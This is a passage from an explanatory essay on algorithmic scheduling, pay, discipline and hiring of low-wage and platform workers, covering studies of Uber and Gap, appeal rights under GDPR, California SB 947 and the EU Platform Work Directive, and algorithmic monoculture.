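The law had no measurable effect on psychological distress, even though the Shift Project had found distress to be very common among workers with cancelled shifts. Harknett and colleagues also estimated that if all six kinds of unpredictability they measured disappeared, the share of workers sleeping well would rise from 31 to 80 per cent. This is a very long extrapolation, since the law had reduced the average number of kinds each worker faced by only about 0.5, from nearly 3.

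The study's main weakness is that it covers only one city. In June 2026 the US Department of Labor gave *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty* a low rating for causal evidence, because other changes in Seattle at the same time could have produced the same results. The effects were also smaller when Harknett and colleagues compared Seattle with places just outside it. Employers might have extended the new practices to nearby shops, which would hide part of the law's effect, or the whole region might have been improving anyway.

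The two studies make it likely that hourly workers sleep better when their schedules become more predictable, even if nobody improves the software. They don't show that repairing the software would do less, because neither study tested that. Seattle's law may also have changed what the software did, since some employers may have added the extra pay for late changes to its calculation. A survey of workers could not detect this. The extra pay works like the $10 charge that Denise's head office could add to its own calculation, except that the city decides whether to keep the charge.

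Gap could withdraw its improvements at any time, while employers in Seattle had to obey a law. Yet two years later, more than 40 per cent of the workers the law covered still received less than two weeks' notice.

### Pay

Short and uneven hours push people into other work. In the Gap study, 49 per cent of part-time sales staff had a second job. Suppose Denise gets only 12 hours at the shop one week and spends her evenings driving for a ride-hailing platform. She can choose her hours on the platform but, unlike at the shop, she doesn't know what each one will pay.

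The law professor Veena Dubal calls one form of this "algorithmic wage discrimination". Kala (2025) describes it as paying individual workers different hourly wages for the same task, based on preferences an algorithm has inferred. Kala compares it to perfect price discrimination, in which a seller charges each customer the most they would pay. The platform similarly pays each worker the least they would accept. If Denise usually takes a certain trip for $8 and another driver won't take it for less than $11, the platform can offer Denise $8 and the other driver $11.

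A platform could pay each driver the least they will accept and still pass a fairness audit. If half the women and half the men accept $8 and the rest hold out for $11, average pay is $9.50 for both groups. The drivers who get $8 can complain under the ethics framing, because equal pay for equal work is a moral standard that applies to individuals as well as groups. But the platform can pay them less only because it knows what they have accepted before, while they don't know what it offers anyone else.

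*On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Dubal, 2023) draws on several years of ethnographic research to argue that algorithmic pay systems make it harder for people to achieve economic stability through work. Ethnography is a good way to learn what it is like to work for unpredictable pay, but it is less suited to proving that a platform offered two drivers different amounts for the same trip because of their past behaviour, since each driver sees only her own offers.

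Binns and colleagues used data closer to the platform's own records. In Britain, people have a legal right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. With help from the non-profit Worker Info Exchange, 258 Uber drivers used this right and pooled their records. These covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024, more evidence than most groups of workers have collected about the company that manages them.

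Uber used to calculate fares from time and distance and keep a fixed share, most recently 25 per cent. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, and by that summer it had extended it to the rest of the UK. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary separately from trip to trip. Uber stopped showing drivers what passengers had paid, and it forbids drivers to ask passengers.

| Average pay per hour, before drivers' costs | Year before | Year after |
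|---|---|---|
| Counting all time available for work | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Counting only time driving to or carrying passengers | £37.01 | £35.91 |

After adjusting for inflation, hourly pay fell by 14 per cent on the first measure, which includes waiting time, but only 3 per cent on the second, which excludes it. Dividing hourly pay on the first measure by hourly pay on the second suggests that drivers were busy for about 60 per cent of the time before the change and 53 per cent after. On this rough calculation, extra waiting accounts for about four-fifths of the 14 per cent fall.

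Drivers may be waiting longer for reasons unrelated to the pricing algorithm. Drivers told the researchers that Uber had recruited too many people, and one pointed out that it costs Uber nothing to have all of them on the road at once. If over-recruitment is the main cause of the extra waiting, going back to the old pricing formula would recover only a small part of the lost pay. Paying drivers for waiting, as the tribunal's definition of working time implies, would give Uber a reason to recruit fewer of them. It might also leave some current drivers unable to drive for Uber.

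Dynamic pricing changed how Uber and its drivers divide the fare. Uber still kept an average of 25 per cent of each fare, as the company had said, but it took a larger share of expensive trips. Suppose a driver makes one trip for £10 and another for £40. With a fixed 25 per cent share, Uber gets £12.50. If it takes 10 per cent of the cheap fare and 40 per cent of the expensive one, the average of the two percentages is still 25, but Uber gets £17. Binns and colleagues found that the amount Uber kept for each hour of a driver's work, before its other costs, rose from £8.47 to £11.70. The earlier figure comes mostly from the pandemic, so it is not an ideal baseline.

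Of the 114 drivers with records for both the year before and the year after, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more. The two groups did not differ clearly in how much they worked or how experienced they were.

The finding that pay became less predictable is weaker than it first appears. Binns and colleagues trained statistical models on one year's trips and used them to predict pay in another year. A model trained on 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay far less accurately than guessing the average. Yet a model trained on 2017 trips explained 79 per cent of the variation in 2023 pay. Uber had changed the meaning of one field in its records in February 2022, which may have distorted the models' predictions. By 2024, a model trained on the previous year's trips again predicted pay well, so drivers may be able to relearn what trips pay.

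TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025) reports Uber's reply that it did not recognise the figures. Uber said that British drivers had earned more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, up from a year earlier, and that they get a weekly breakdown of how fares are divided. The total doesn't contradict the study, because £1 billion shared among about 100,000 drivers is £10,000 each for three months, and hourly pay depends on how long they worked, including the time they spent waiting. A weekly breakdown also doesn't show a driver what Uber took from a particular trip.

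Uber's stronger objection would be that the 258 drivers volunteered through an organisation that campaigns for drivers, so they may have had more problems than most. Binns and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing from the effects of changes in demand, traffic or the number of drivers.

The study also doesn't prove algorithmic wage discrimination in Dubal's sense. Uber's chief executive has told investors about "targeting of different trips to different drivers based on their preferences", which suggests that personal data affect who gets which offer. But offering drivers different trips isn't the same as paying them differently for the same trip. To show unequal pay, researchers would have to see what Uber offered several drivers for the same trip at the same moment.

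Software is also only part of the reason platform work pays badly. Human Rights Watch (2025) surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas and found that, after expenses and the cost of benefits, their median pay was $5.12 an hour including tips, nearly 30 per cent below the federal minimum wage. A company could pay just as little with a simple published rate per mile if its workers had no right to a minimum wage. But giving them that right would not end personalised pay. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Algorithmic wage discrimination requires policy solutions that enforce predictability* points out that Uber and Lyft could still use it above a legal minimum.

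### Discipline and dismissal

Software can discipline workers by counting things like missed clock-ins, slow work or customer complaints, and acting when the count passes a limit. At Denise's chain, a manager signs the warning. A platform can deactivate workers, meaning it suspends or closes their accounts, which stops their work immediately.

The best-known statement about automatic dismissal is a 2018 letter in which Amazon described a system that automatically generated warnings and terminations for its warehouse workers who missed productivity targets. Amazon later denied that it dismissed people automatically.

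Both statements could be accurate if software produced the termination notices and managers approved them. The significance of that approval would depend on how often managers refused it. If they cancelled 150 of 300 notices in a year, they would be making real decisions, but if they cancelled only three, the productivity target would in effect determine who lost their job, even though a manager approved each dismissal. A record of cancelled notices would settle the question, but the letter and the denial do not.

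Platforms can fire workers without any person signing off on the decision. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) describes workers whom companies discipline and fire through algorithms that can be "opaque, error-prone, and discriminatory". It covers seven companies, including Uber, DoorDash, Instacart and Amazon Flex. Six of them use algorithms with opaque rules to assign jobs and set pay, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Major Companies Violate Gig Workers' Rights* (2025). The research included interviews with 95 workers and a survey in Texas, according to the organisation's *Testimony Before the Alaska House Committee on Labor and Commerce* (2026).

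Interviews can show how a deactivation happens and how it affects the worker, but it is much harder to find out how common deactivation is. If 25 of 127 randomly chosen workers had lost an account, the true share among all workers could easily be anywhere from 13 to 27 per cent. A survey of current platform workers would also miss many who lost their accounts and never returned, so it would tend to underestimate how common permanent deactivation is. Workers who have lost an account often can't tell whether software or a person closed it.

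A reliable rate of account closures would require the platforms' own records, including the reasons for the closures and the number of people working at the time. The number of mistaken closures would also matter, and estimating it depends partly on how many workers appeal and how often they succeed.

A platform might also penalise workers without closing their accounts. One driver in the Uber study said that after he turned down two trips, he got no more offers for a while and wondered whether the system was ignoring him. He felt he had better take the next trip even if it didn't suit him. Binns and colleagues found that drivers whose hourly pay held up under dynamic pricing tended to accept somewhat more of the trips Uber offered them. This fits the driver's suspicion, but those drivers may also have accepted more trips because they were offered better ones.

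In the power framing, the fact that drivers can't find out whether Uber punishes them for refusing trips matters more than whether it does. If they accept bad trips because they fear a penalty, the company benefits from its power over them without having to use it. Publishing the rule might end that fear if there is no penalty, and would at least tell drivers what the penalty is if there is one.

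### The employers' case

Employers have good reasons to prefer software to a manager's judgement, including consistency. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that when a person's decisions produce unequal results, the cause is almost impossible to isolate, whereas an algorithm's decisions are reproducible and others can test it for bias under controlled conditions. Human managers also set a low standard for comparison. Rieke and colleagues cite an analysis of many hiring experiments which found that racial discrimination had barely changed in 25 years. Upturn (2021) criticises hiring software, but told an Illinois task force that people should not ignore vendors' claim that it can reduce bias between individuals.

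Reproducible decisions make a bias easier to prove, but only for someone who can reproduce them. The argument for using software is therefore strong when outsiders can test it, but much weaker for the software that most hourly workers encounter, because employers and vendors rarely allow such tests. Rieke and colleagues, for example, could not see any scores.

Software may also reduce favouritism. A manager who writes the schedule by hand can give the best shifts to friends and the worst to anyone who complains. The Gap experiment offers some indirect evidence. When managers overrode the software, the most experienced workers gained the most stability, apparently because managers favoured them. But less experienced workers did not lose any stability, and rewarding experience isn't the same as rewarding friends. Software can also hide favouritism, since a manager may still edit the schedule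 it produces.

Flexibility is a real benefit, especially for platform workers. Denise can start driving after her children are asleep and stop when she likes, which few shops would allow. But being free to log in doesn't guarantee paid work. In most months since 2023, the drivers in the British study spent more time waiting for their next job than carrying passengers. In shops, software mostly gives flexibility to the employer. Gap's staff could usually say when they were unavailable, but not when they would work. The shift-swapping app is an exception because it gives workers flexibility too.

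Employers also expect software to save money. Matching staff to customers does help a shop make a profit, but software shouldn't get credit for all the savings employers expect. At Gap, managers spent hours correcting its schedules. One manager's weekly scheduling time fell from three or four hours before the experiment to an hour and a half once shifts were more regular. Vendors had dismissed managers' objections to the software as "emotional scheduling", but the sales figures suggest the managers were right.

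Finally, employers can argue that critics blame software for conditions that low-wage work has always had. Shops had short-notice shifts, personality tests and unfair dismissals before they had algorithms. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Vision 2020* (2020) treats scheduling largely as a matter of how front-line managers behave, because they schedule people. The experiment at Gap partly supports this, since managers made schedules steadier without new software. But head office had set a limit on hours, and if managers exceeded it, an email went round the district with their store highlighted in red.

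The law also influences which software employers adopt. Rogers (2020) argues in *The Law and Political Economy of Workplace Technological Change* that American labour law gives employers broad rights to collect data about their workers, use it to develop technology and introduce that technology, typically regardless of what the workers want. The software could be designed differently. At Gap, a manager who wanted to reuse last week's schedule had to override the scheduling software, but one Gap manager recalled that the system at a previous job let managers enter a recurring shift once and then filled it in every week.

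## Appeal, human review and the right to contest

Gap's managers could override the scheduling software, but their staff could only ask them to. Denise can't even ask before she gets a warning, because head office has told managers to act on every absence flag without first discussing it with the worker. Several rights might help her, and they are easy to confuse.

### Five ways to answer a decision

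An explanation would tell Denise that she got the warning for three missing clock-ins in 90 days. She would see at once that one of the three is false, but knowing this would not cancel the warning.

Recourse is something a person could change to get a different result. Computer scientists have written programs that search for the smallest such change. For the chain's hiring score, that might be offering to work on Saturdays, which some applicants could do, or having no gap in their job history, which applicants can't change afterwards. A worker who uses recourse adapts to the decision instead of challenging it. This may be useful to someone who really was absent three times, but not to Denise, who was at work all day.

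In human review, a person checks the software's output whether or not the worker asks, which protects workers who don't know that anything has gone wrong. In an appeal, someone who can reverse the decision reconsiders it at the worker's request. The worker can then present evidence that is not in the company's records, such as a statement from a colleague who worked the same shift.

Collective contestation is a challenge by a group of workers, or by a union or association, to a rule or a pattern of decisions. If a faulty clock update reached 400 shops, each appeal would correct one warning, while a union that had collected the warnings might notice that they all began on the same night. Sometimes an individual appeal can't fix the problem. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, describe a 2020 ruling by a court in Bologna that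 Deliveroo's system unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even for illness or a strike. A rider who appealed might have learned only that the record correctly showed she had missed her shift, because the fault was in the rule.

### What an appeal needs

For an appeal to work, the worker has to know about the decision, learn the reasons for it and see the data behind it. The person who hears the appeal has to be independent of whoever made the decision and able to reverse it. The worker also needs an income while she waits.

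Michigan's unemployment agency had an appeal process, but many people learned too late that they needed it. From October 2013 until 2015, the agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud. It sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over a 13-week quarter. If someone earned $1,000 a week for six weeks, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other seven, she would appear to have earned about $460 a week throughout and hidden those earnings while claiming. The system sent questionnaires, often to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended, and could find fraud if nobody answered. The state then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took some of it from wages and tax refunds.

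When the agency eventually reviewed the accusations, it found that 85 per cent of the 40,195 that MiDAS had made on its own were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, and 44 per cent of those, about 10,000, were also wrong. The lower rate doesn't prove that staff caught many errors, since they may have handled clearer cases.

On the substitution test, the agency would have prevented much of this harm if it had either stopped averaging people's earnings or made sure they heard about an accusation in time to answer it.

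Several Uber drivers knew about the decisions against them but couldn't find out what they had supposedly done. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber notified them that it had closed their accounts for fraud, and they lost a significant part of their income. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* adds that most of the messages gave no specifics and that Uber called its decisions final. A driver who doesn't know which trip is in question can't look for the receipt or explain the detour, and can do little more than deny the fraud.

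The drivers sued under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). With some exceptions, it prohibits decisions that seriously affect people and rely solely on automated processing. Uber replied that its staff had reviewed the cases. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this defence because the reviews were only "a symbolic act", according to Eurofound's summary of the ruling. The court also refused to let Uber cite trade secrets to withhold information that drivers needed to understand the decisions.

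In related cases, the court recognised drivers' right to meaningful information about how Uber and its rival Ola match drivers to passengers, detect fraud and set prices, according to IViR's *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court’s Uber & Ola rulings*. Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* reports that Ola had to disclose the "fraud probability scores" and "earnings profiles" its software used to allocate work and set pay. That title is mistaken, because the rulings concerned data, not employment status.

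Drivers had a right to information but did not get it promptly. In October 2023 the court found that Uber had failed to comply and imposed a penalty of €584,000, Eurofound reports. An appeal also requires more than information, because a driver who finally learns why Uber closed his account still needs someone to reopen it.

Even a successful appeal can come too late. The Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis of a California bill, recounts how an employer's system dismissed a software developer because of an error in its data and locked him out of his office and computer. By the time the employer resolved the mistake, the developer had missed three weeks' pay. A shop worker who earns $400 a week would lose $1,200 over three weeks, and might have to take another job before anyone ruled on her appeal.

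Workers may therefore avoid disputes that they would win. Simet and Bacciarelli cite Human Rights Watch research across a dozen countries, in which platform drivers accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and endanger their accounts. A quick and reliable appeal could help these drivers even if they never used it, because they would have less reason to fear refusing a ride. Critics of domination value a check on an employer's power for the same reason, even when the employer is doing nothing wrong.

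### Fewer errors or more appeals

To compare an appeal with a better model, suppose a company employs 10,000 people, of whom 100 break a rule. Its software flags 90 of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 9,900, which is 198 people. The company dismisses everyone the software flags.

The software classifies 97.9 per cent of the workforce correctly, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that figure. Yet 198 of the 288 people the company dismisses (69 per cent) have done nothing wrong, because innocent workers far outnumber rule-breakers.

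Suppose that engineers halve the rate of false flags. Alternatively, the company could leave the software alone and offer an appeal. If half of the wrongly dismissed workers appealed and 80 per cent of those won, 79 people would get their jobs back.

| Change | Workers still wrongly dismissed |
|---|---|
| None | 198 |
| Half as many false flags | 99 |
| Appeal | 119 |
| Both | 59 |

If f is the rate of false flags, a the share of wrongly dismissed workers who appeal, and s the share of their appeals that succeed, then:

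wrongly dismissed = 9,900 × f × (1 − a × s)

Halving f has the same effect as raising a × s from zero to a half. With a success rate of 80 per cent, the appeal does better than the repair only if more than 62.5 per cent of wrongly dismissed workers use it. A company could reach that figure by telling workers clearly how to appeal and paying them while they wait for a decision.

Automatic human review happens without a worker having to request it. If a person checked all 288 flags before the company acted and cancelled 80 per cent of the false ones, 40 innocent workers would lose their jobs. If the reviewer cancelled only 5 per cent of the false flags, 188 would, barely fewer than with no review. Reviewers may find it hard to reach 80 per cent without hearing from the workers, who often have the evidence that a flag is wrong.

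The example counts only workers who broke no rule. This favours the repair, because an appeal can also excuse workers who had a good reason for breaking one. But an appeal might also spare some who deserved dismissal, and a company would reasonably want to count them too.

### What reversal rates can tell us

Few real figures are available for this formula. In Human Rights Watch's survey of 127 platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and the platforms later cleared nearly half of those workers of wrongdoing, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. That is roughly 40 workers deactivated and fewer than 20 cleared.

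This is a serious error rate, but it isn't the success rate of appeals. If the platforms cleared 19 of 40 workers, the success rate was 48 per cent if all 40 had appealed, but 76 per cent if only 25 had. Such surveys tend to miss people who lost their accounts for good, so the share who were cleared may be too high. But some of those who were never cleared may also have been innocent, which would make the true error rate higher than the survey figure.

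A platform could publish its reversal rate, but the figure would be hard to interpret on its own. Suppose that half of the 90 rule-breakers in the invented company also appeal and always lose. The company would hear 144 appeals and uphold 79 of them, or 55 per cent. After the repair it would hear about 95 and uphold about 40, or 42 per cent. The rate would fall because the software had improved, but it would also fall if the people hearing appeals stopped reading them. An auditor could find out which had happened by reinvestigating a random sample of dismissals, including those that nobody appealed. Michigan's agency did something similar when it reviewed its past accusations.

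### How California's right of appeal disappeared

California's legislature has twice passed a bill restricting automated dismissals. The first, SB 7, originally gave workers the right to appeal and to correct false data. Amendments in the Assembly removed both rights, along with workers' right to sue, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 7* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. He objected that it required employers to give notice of even harmless software and restricted the use of customer ratings. He also wanted to first see how well forthcoming privacy regulations worked.

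Employers had complained that the right to correct data was unworkable, because a worker could "correct" every record of arriving late and the bill did not say what would happen if her employer disagreed. This is a fair objection to letting workers edit their own records, but it is also a reason to allow appeals, in which someone other than the worker would decide which version was true.

The second bill, SB 947, initially offered more protection in some respects than the amended SB 7, but lost much of it between June and September 2026. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows the changes between versions, including the replacement of "worker" with "employee". Newsom signed the bill on 30 September.

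| | SB 7 before amendments | SB 7 as passed | SB 947 in June 2026 | SB 947 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees |
| Human check | Independent corroborating evidence | Review of the output and any other relevant information | Independent investigation | Corroboration, possibly from the same data |
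| Worker's own data | Access | Copy of last 12 months | Copy of last 12 months | Description |
| Right to correct data | Yes | No | No | No |
| Right of appeal | Yes | No | No | No |
| Worker can sue | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, takes effect on 1 July 2027. An employer may not discipline or dismiss anyone solely on the basis of an automated system. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the output, and must drop the output if that person can't corroborate it or finds it misleading. The employer must also send the employee a notice naming someone to contact for more information. The text does not require that contact, or anyone else, to reconsider the decision.

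The requirement for corroboration is also weaker than it sounds, because the reviewer may use "data that was collected or used to produce" the output, or other relevant information. If this law applied to Denise's warning, a reviewer could open the time-clock records, find three missing clock-ins and confirm the flag from the same incomplete records that produced it. The June version would have required an independent investigation, which might have included asking her manager whether she was at work.

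Lawyers may persuade employers to do more than the law requires. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) tells employers that a reviewer will need to examine information such as personnel files and interviews with witnesses. The statute lists these only as examples of what supporting information may include.

The law might not cover Denise's flag. It applies to outputs derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence, and excludes calculators and databases. The chain could argue that its software only counts missing clock-ins. If that argument succeeded, the law would cover a sophisticated model but not a crude rule that made more mistakes.

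One provision helps workers a good deal. Once someone shows in a legal action that an employer used an automated system to discipline an employee, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. But only the state labour commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors can bring such an action, not employees themselves, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026).

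These officials have limited resources. When the legislature considered SB 7, the labour commissioner's office warned that it would need extra money if it received "more than a few dozen" complaints a year, in a state with nearly 17 million wage and salary earners. The standard penalty under SB 947 is $500 per violation. Suppose that checking a flag properly costs an employer $200, and that the state catches one in fifty employers who skip the check. An employer who skips it then saves $200 and faces an expected penalty of $10. Courts can add lawyers' fees and punitive damages, which may worry a large company more than the $500 does.

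### Rights in Europe

The GDPR gives European workers some protection against fully automated dismissal, and a group of Uber drivers in France eventually got regulators to enforce it. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, complained to the French data protection authority on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority took over the case because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, and in August 2026 it fined the company €824,990,000.

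The Dutch authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber automatically suspended drivers it suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and permanently closed accounts with persistently low ratings. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* states that Uber has stopped these violations but appealed against the fine. Uber replied, as quoted in AJC (2026), that it had discontinued the policies years ago and that drivers now have human reviews and can appeal.

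The complaint led to a ruling on the whole system, which no driver's individual appeal could have achieved. But it took six years, and a fine doesn't compensate a driver for the weeks when he couldn't work. The drivers therefore needed individual appeals as well as a collective challenge.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further for the roughly 43 million people who work through apps. Only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker. Platforms must give workers information about their automated systems, human review of significant decisions and a way to contest those decisions, as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports. Platforms have two weeks to answer a request for review. The people who oversee the software must have the training and authority to overrule it, and the Directive protects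 them from dismissal for doing so.

It also requires platforms to consult workers' representatives before changing the systems, and to provide a private channel where workers can talk and organise. These rules could have let Deliveroo's riders object to the penalty for striking before the software began to apply it.

The Directive still leaves the first review to the platform, so the reviewer may not be very independent. It also covers only digital platforms, so if Denise lived in Europe, she could use it to contest the loss of her driving account but not a warning from the hardware chain.

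Most workers can't use it yet. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* (Stawiska, 2026). Haász (2026) names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and notes that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic have carried out parts of the Directive. Simet and Bacciarelli point out that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft just before the deadline. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments for such delays, and last year it fined Germany €34 million over a late law to protect whistle-blowers.

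### Applicants and the suit against Eightfold

Job applicants usually find it harder than employees to contest a decision, because they may never learn that software scored them. In January 2026 two Californian job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, a company whose software ranks applicants for large employers. They allege that Eightfold compiles profiles of applicants and scores each person from zero to five on how well they match a job, without letting applicants see or correct the results.

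Kistler and Bhaumik's argument relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law. Under the Act, an employer must give an applicant a copy of an outside agency's report before rejecting her because of it. If she disputes something in the report, the agency must investigate, usually within 30 days. Kistler and Bhaumik say that Eightfold's scores are reports of this kind. Eightfold denies collecting data from social media and says it uses information from applicants and its customers. The argument depends largely on whether Eightfold acts like a credit bureau, assembling information about people for others to use, or merely supplies software that employers use to assess their own applicants.

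Kistler and Bhaumik are claiming a right to see their own scores, and don't have to prove that those scores were biased or even wrong. The applicants suing Workday, by contrast, need statistics that they have struggled to get.

It is less certain what applicants could do with the scores. If Eightfold had recorded a two-year gap that never happened, an applicant could have it removed. If the gap was real but the model gave it too much weight, a right to correct facts would help her very little, because she would be disputing a judgement. The employer could also correct the record and still reject her.

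### Cost, rubber stamps and unequal use

Employers' main objection to these rights is their cost. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, the Assembly Appropriations Committee estimated that SB 7 would cost $3 million a year if ten state bodies each needed two extra employees at $150,000 per employee. Business groups argued that SB 947 would impose compliance costs and expensive lawsuits on even the smallest employers, and would discourage companies from developing tools that might reduce bias.

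Appeals can also save a company money. If each of the 144 appeals at the invented company took four hours at $50 an hour, they would cost $28,800. If it cost $1,000 to recruit and train a replacement for each of the 79 people who won, the company would avoid spending $79,000. But the savings depend on workers being expensive to replace. A platform with more drivers than it needs loses almost nothing when it wrongly dismisses one, so it has little reason to offer an appeal unless the law requires it. Workers who are easy to replace therefore have the greatest need of a legal right to appeal.

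Reviewers may also approve whatever the software recommends. Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people generally can't provide the protection these policies expect. They often defer to a bad recommendation or override a good one. Worse, their presence can make a flawed system look safe and leave them to take the blame for it. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show by experiment that the proposed oversight works before anyone relies on it.

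Michigan's 44 per cent and the Amsterdam court's finding about Uber's reviews both support him. His criticism is strongest against routine review, in which someone looks at the same data as the software and has no particular reason to doubt the decision. In an appeal, the reviewer also hears from a person who does have a reason to doubt it and may bring new evidence. That should make it harder to approve the decision without thinking, though it would not help if the reviewer had a quota to meet or feared annoying head office.

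An employer could test its reviewers by occasionally giving them flags it knows are false and counting how many they cancel. Neither version of California's bill required such a test.

Appeals may also mainly help workers who are already better placed. A worker has to know she can appeal, have time to do it and be able to write a convincing account, perhaps in a second language. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, reports that nearly two in five people in the Netherlands don't know they have a right to human intervention in automated decisions.

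For some workers, this can reverse the comparison between an appeal and a better model. Suppose the 198 wrongly dismissed people include 99 who have savings and fluent English and 99 who have neither. If 80 per cent of the first group appeal and 20 per cent of the second, half of them appeal overall, as before, and 119 people remain wrongly dismissed, but 83 of them belong to the second group. Halving the false flags would have left only about 50 people in each group wrongly dismissed, a much better result for the second group than the appeal.

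Those who see these harms as a matter of power therefore can't assume that every right of appeal helps the least powerful. Much depends on whether the company or the worker has to act first. If the company must hear from a worker before it dismisses her, she gets a hearing without having to know the law or find a lawyer. A union representative could attend and might recognise a problem from other cases. The worker would also still be earning, so she could afford to wait for the decision.

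## How one decision leads to the next

Suppose the chain dismisses Denise without a hearing over three recorded absences, one of them false. She starts applying for other jobs as her savings run out, and each employer asks why she left her last job.

Entrenchment happens when one adverse decision makes later ones more likely or harder to escape. A single error does not always have this effect. If the manager had torn up the false warning the same afternoon and no record had survived, it could not have counted against Denise later.

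Entrenchment also differs from a lasting disparity between groups. Suppose equal numbers of women and men apply to an employer every year, and it turns away 100 women and 50 men each time. If the people turned away are different each year and all find work elsewhere, the disparity lasts but nobody is stuck. If the employer instead turns away the same 75 women and 75 men every year, there is no disparity, but those 150 people may be stuck.

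Decisions can be linked in at least four ways. Employers may use the same vendor's score, or a record may follow a worker from one employer to the next. Employers rarely learn that someone they rejected would have done well. And losing income can make a worker more likely to fail next time.

### Ten employers and one score

Suppose qualified people each apply to the same ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20 per cent of them. If the employers' mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same person is 0.2 to the power of ten, or about one in ten million. If all ten use one vendor's score with the same cut-off, the chance is one in five.

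| Wrong rejections per person | People, if mistakes are independent | People, if employers share a score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 107 | 800 |
| One to three | 772 | 0 |
| Four to nine | 121 | 0 |
| All ten | 0 | 200 |

The average applicant gets two wrong rejections in either case. Each employer's fairness metrics can also be the same in both cases, so an auditor who examined the employers one at a time could not tell the cases apart.

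Rejections based on a shared score result from that score, not from one another. But the shared score means that applying elsewhere, the usual remedy for a mistaken rejection, no longer helps. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) recount the case of Kyle Behm, whom one employer after another turned down. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

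Employers may all choose the same ranking of applicants even if this leaves them worse off. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, study two firms that each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can use its own staff's judgement or a more accurate ranking that is available to both. As an invented example, suppose the people they hire have an average rating of 80 if both firms use their own judgement and 78 if both use the shared ranking. If only one firm uses the ranking, its hires average 83 and its rival's average 76. Each firm does better with the ranking whatever the other does, so both adopt it and their hires average 78 instead of 80.

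The loss arises because the firm that picks second has to take the next name on the list its rival used, with the same mistakes in it, whereas its own staff would have made a fresh assessment of everyone left. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the firms' staff but still causes this loss.

Their theorem concerns the quality of the people hired, and they treat the harm to locked-out applicants as a separate problem. The loss of quality may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of market it models, and *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that welfare can improve greatly when firms use a shared score strategically instead of simply following it. But the same few people can still be rejected every time, even when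 overall welfare is high.

### How often the same people fail

Real screening systems are never identical, so researchers have to measure how much their mistakes overlap. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared competing products from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon that recognised spoken commands, emotions in faces or the sentiment of a text. On one set of recordings, three products had error rates of 22, 26 and 47 per cent. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7 per cent of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9 per cent. Shared failures were more common than expected by chance in all eleven datasets.

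Improving one product did little for people whom all the products had failed. On average, only 10 per cent of a product's improvement came from cases that both its rivals got wrong, even though these cases made up 27 per cent of those it could have improved on.

Toups and colleagues roughly reproduced the pattern by assuming that about a quarter of cases were three and a half times as hard as average. In the example of the ten employers, each would wrongly reject 70 per cent of the qualified applicants in the harder quarter and 3.3 per cent of the rest. The overall rate would still be 20 per cent, but all ten employers would reject about one qualified applicant in 140. That is far fewer than one in five, but about 70,000 times as many as independent mistakes would produce.

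Using the same components sometimes makes errors overlap more. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, found that models trained on exactly the same records generally failed the same individuals more often than models trained on separate samples, even when their error rates were almost identical. The effect was larger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit by race could miss it. But image classifiers' errors overlapped less when the classifiers were built on a shared foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks) than when they were trained from scratch.

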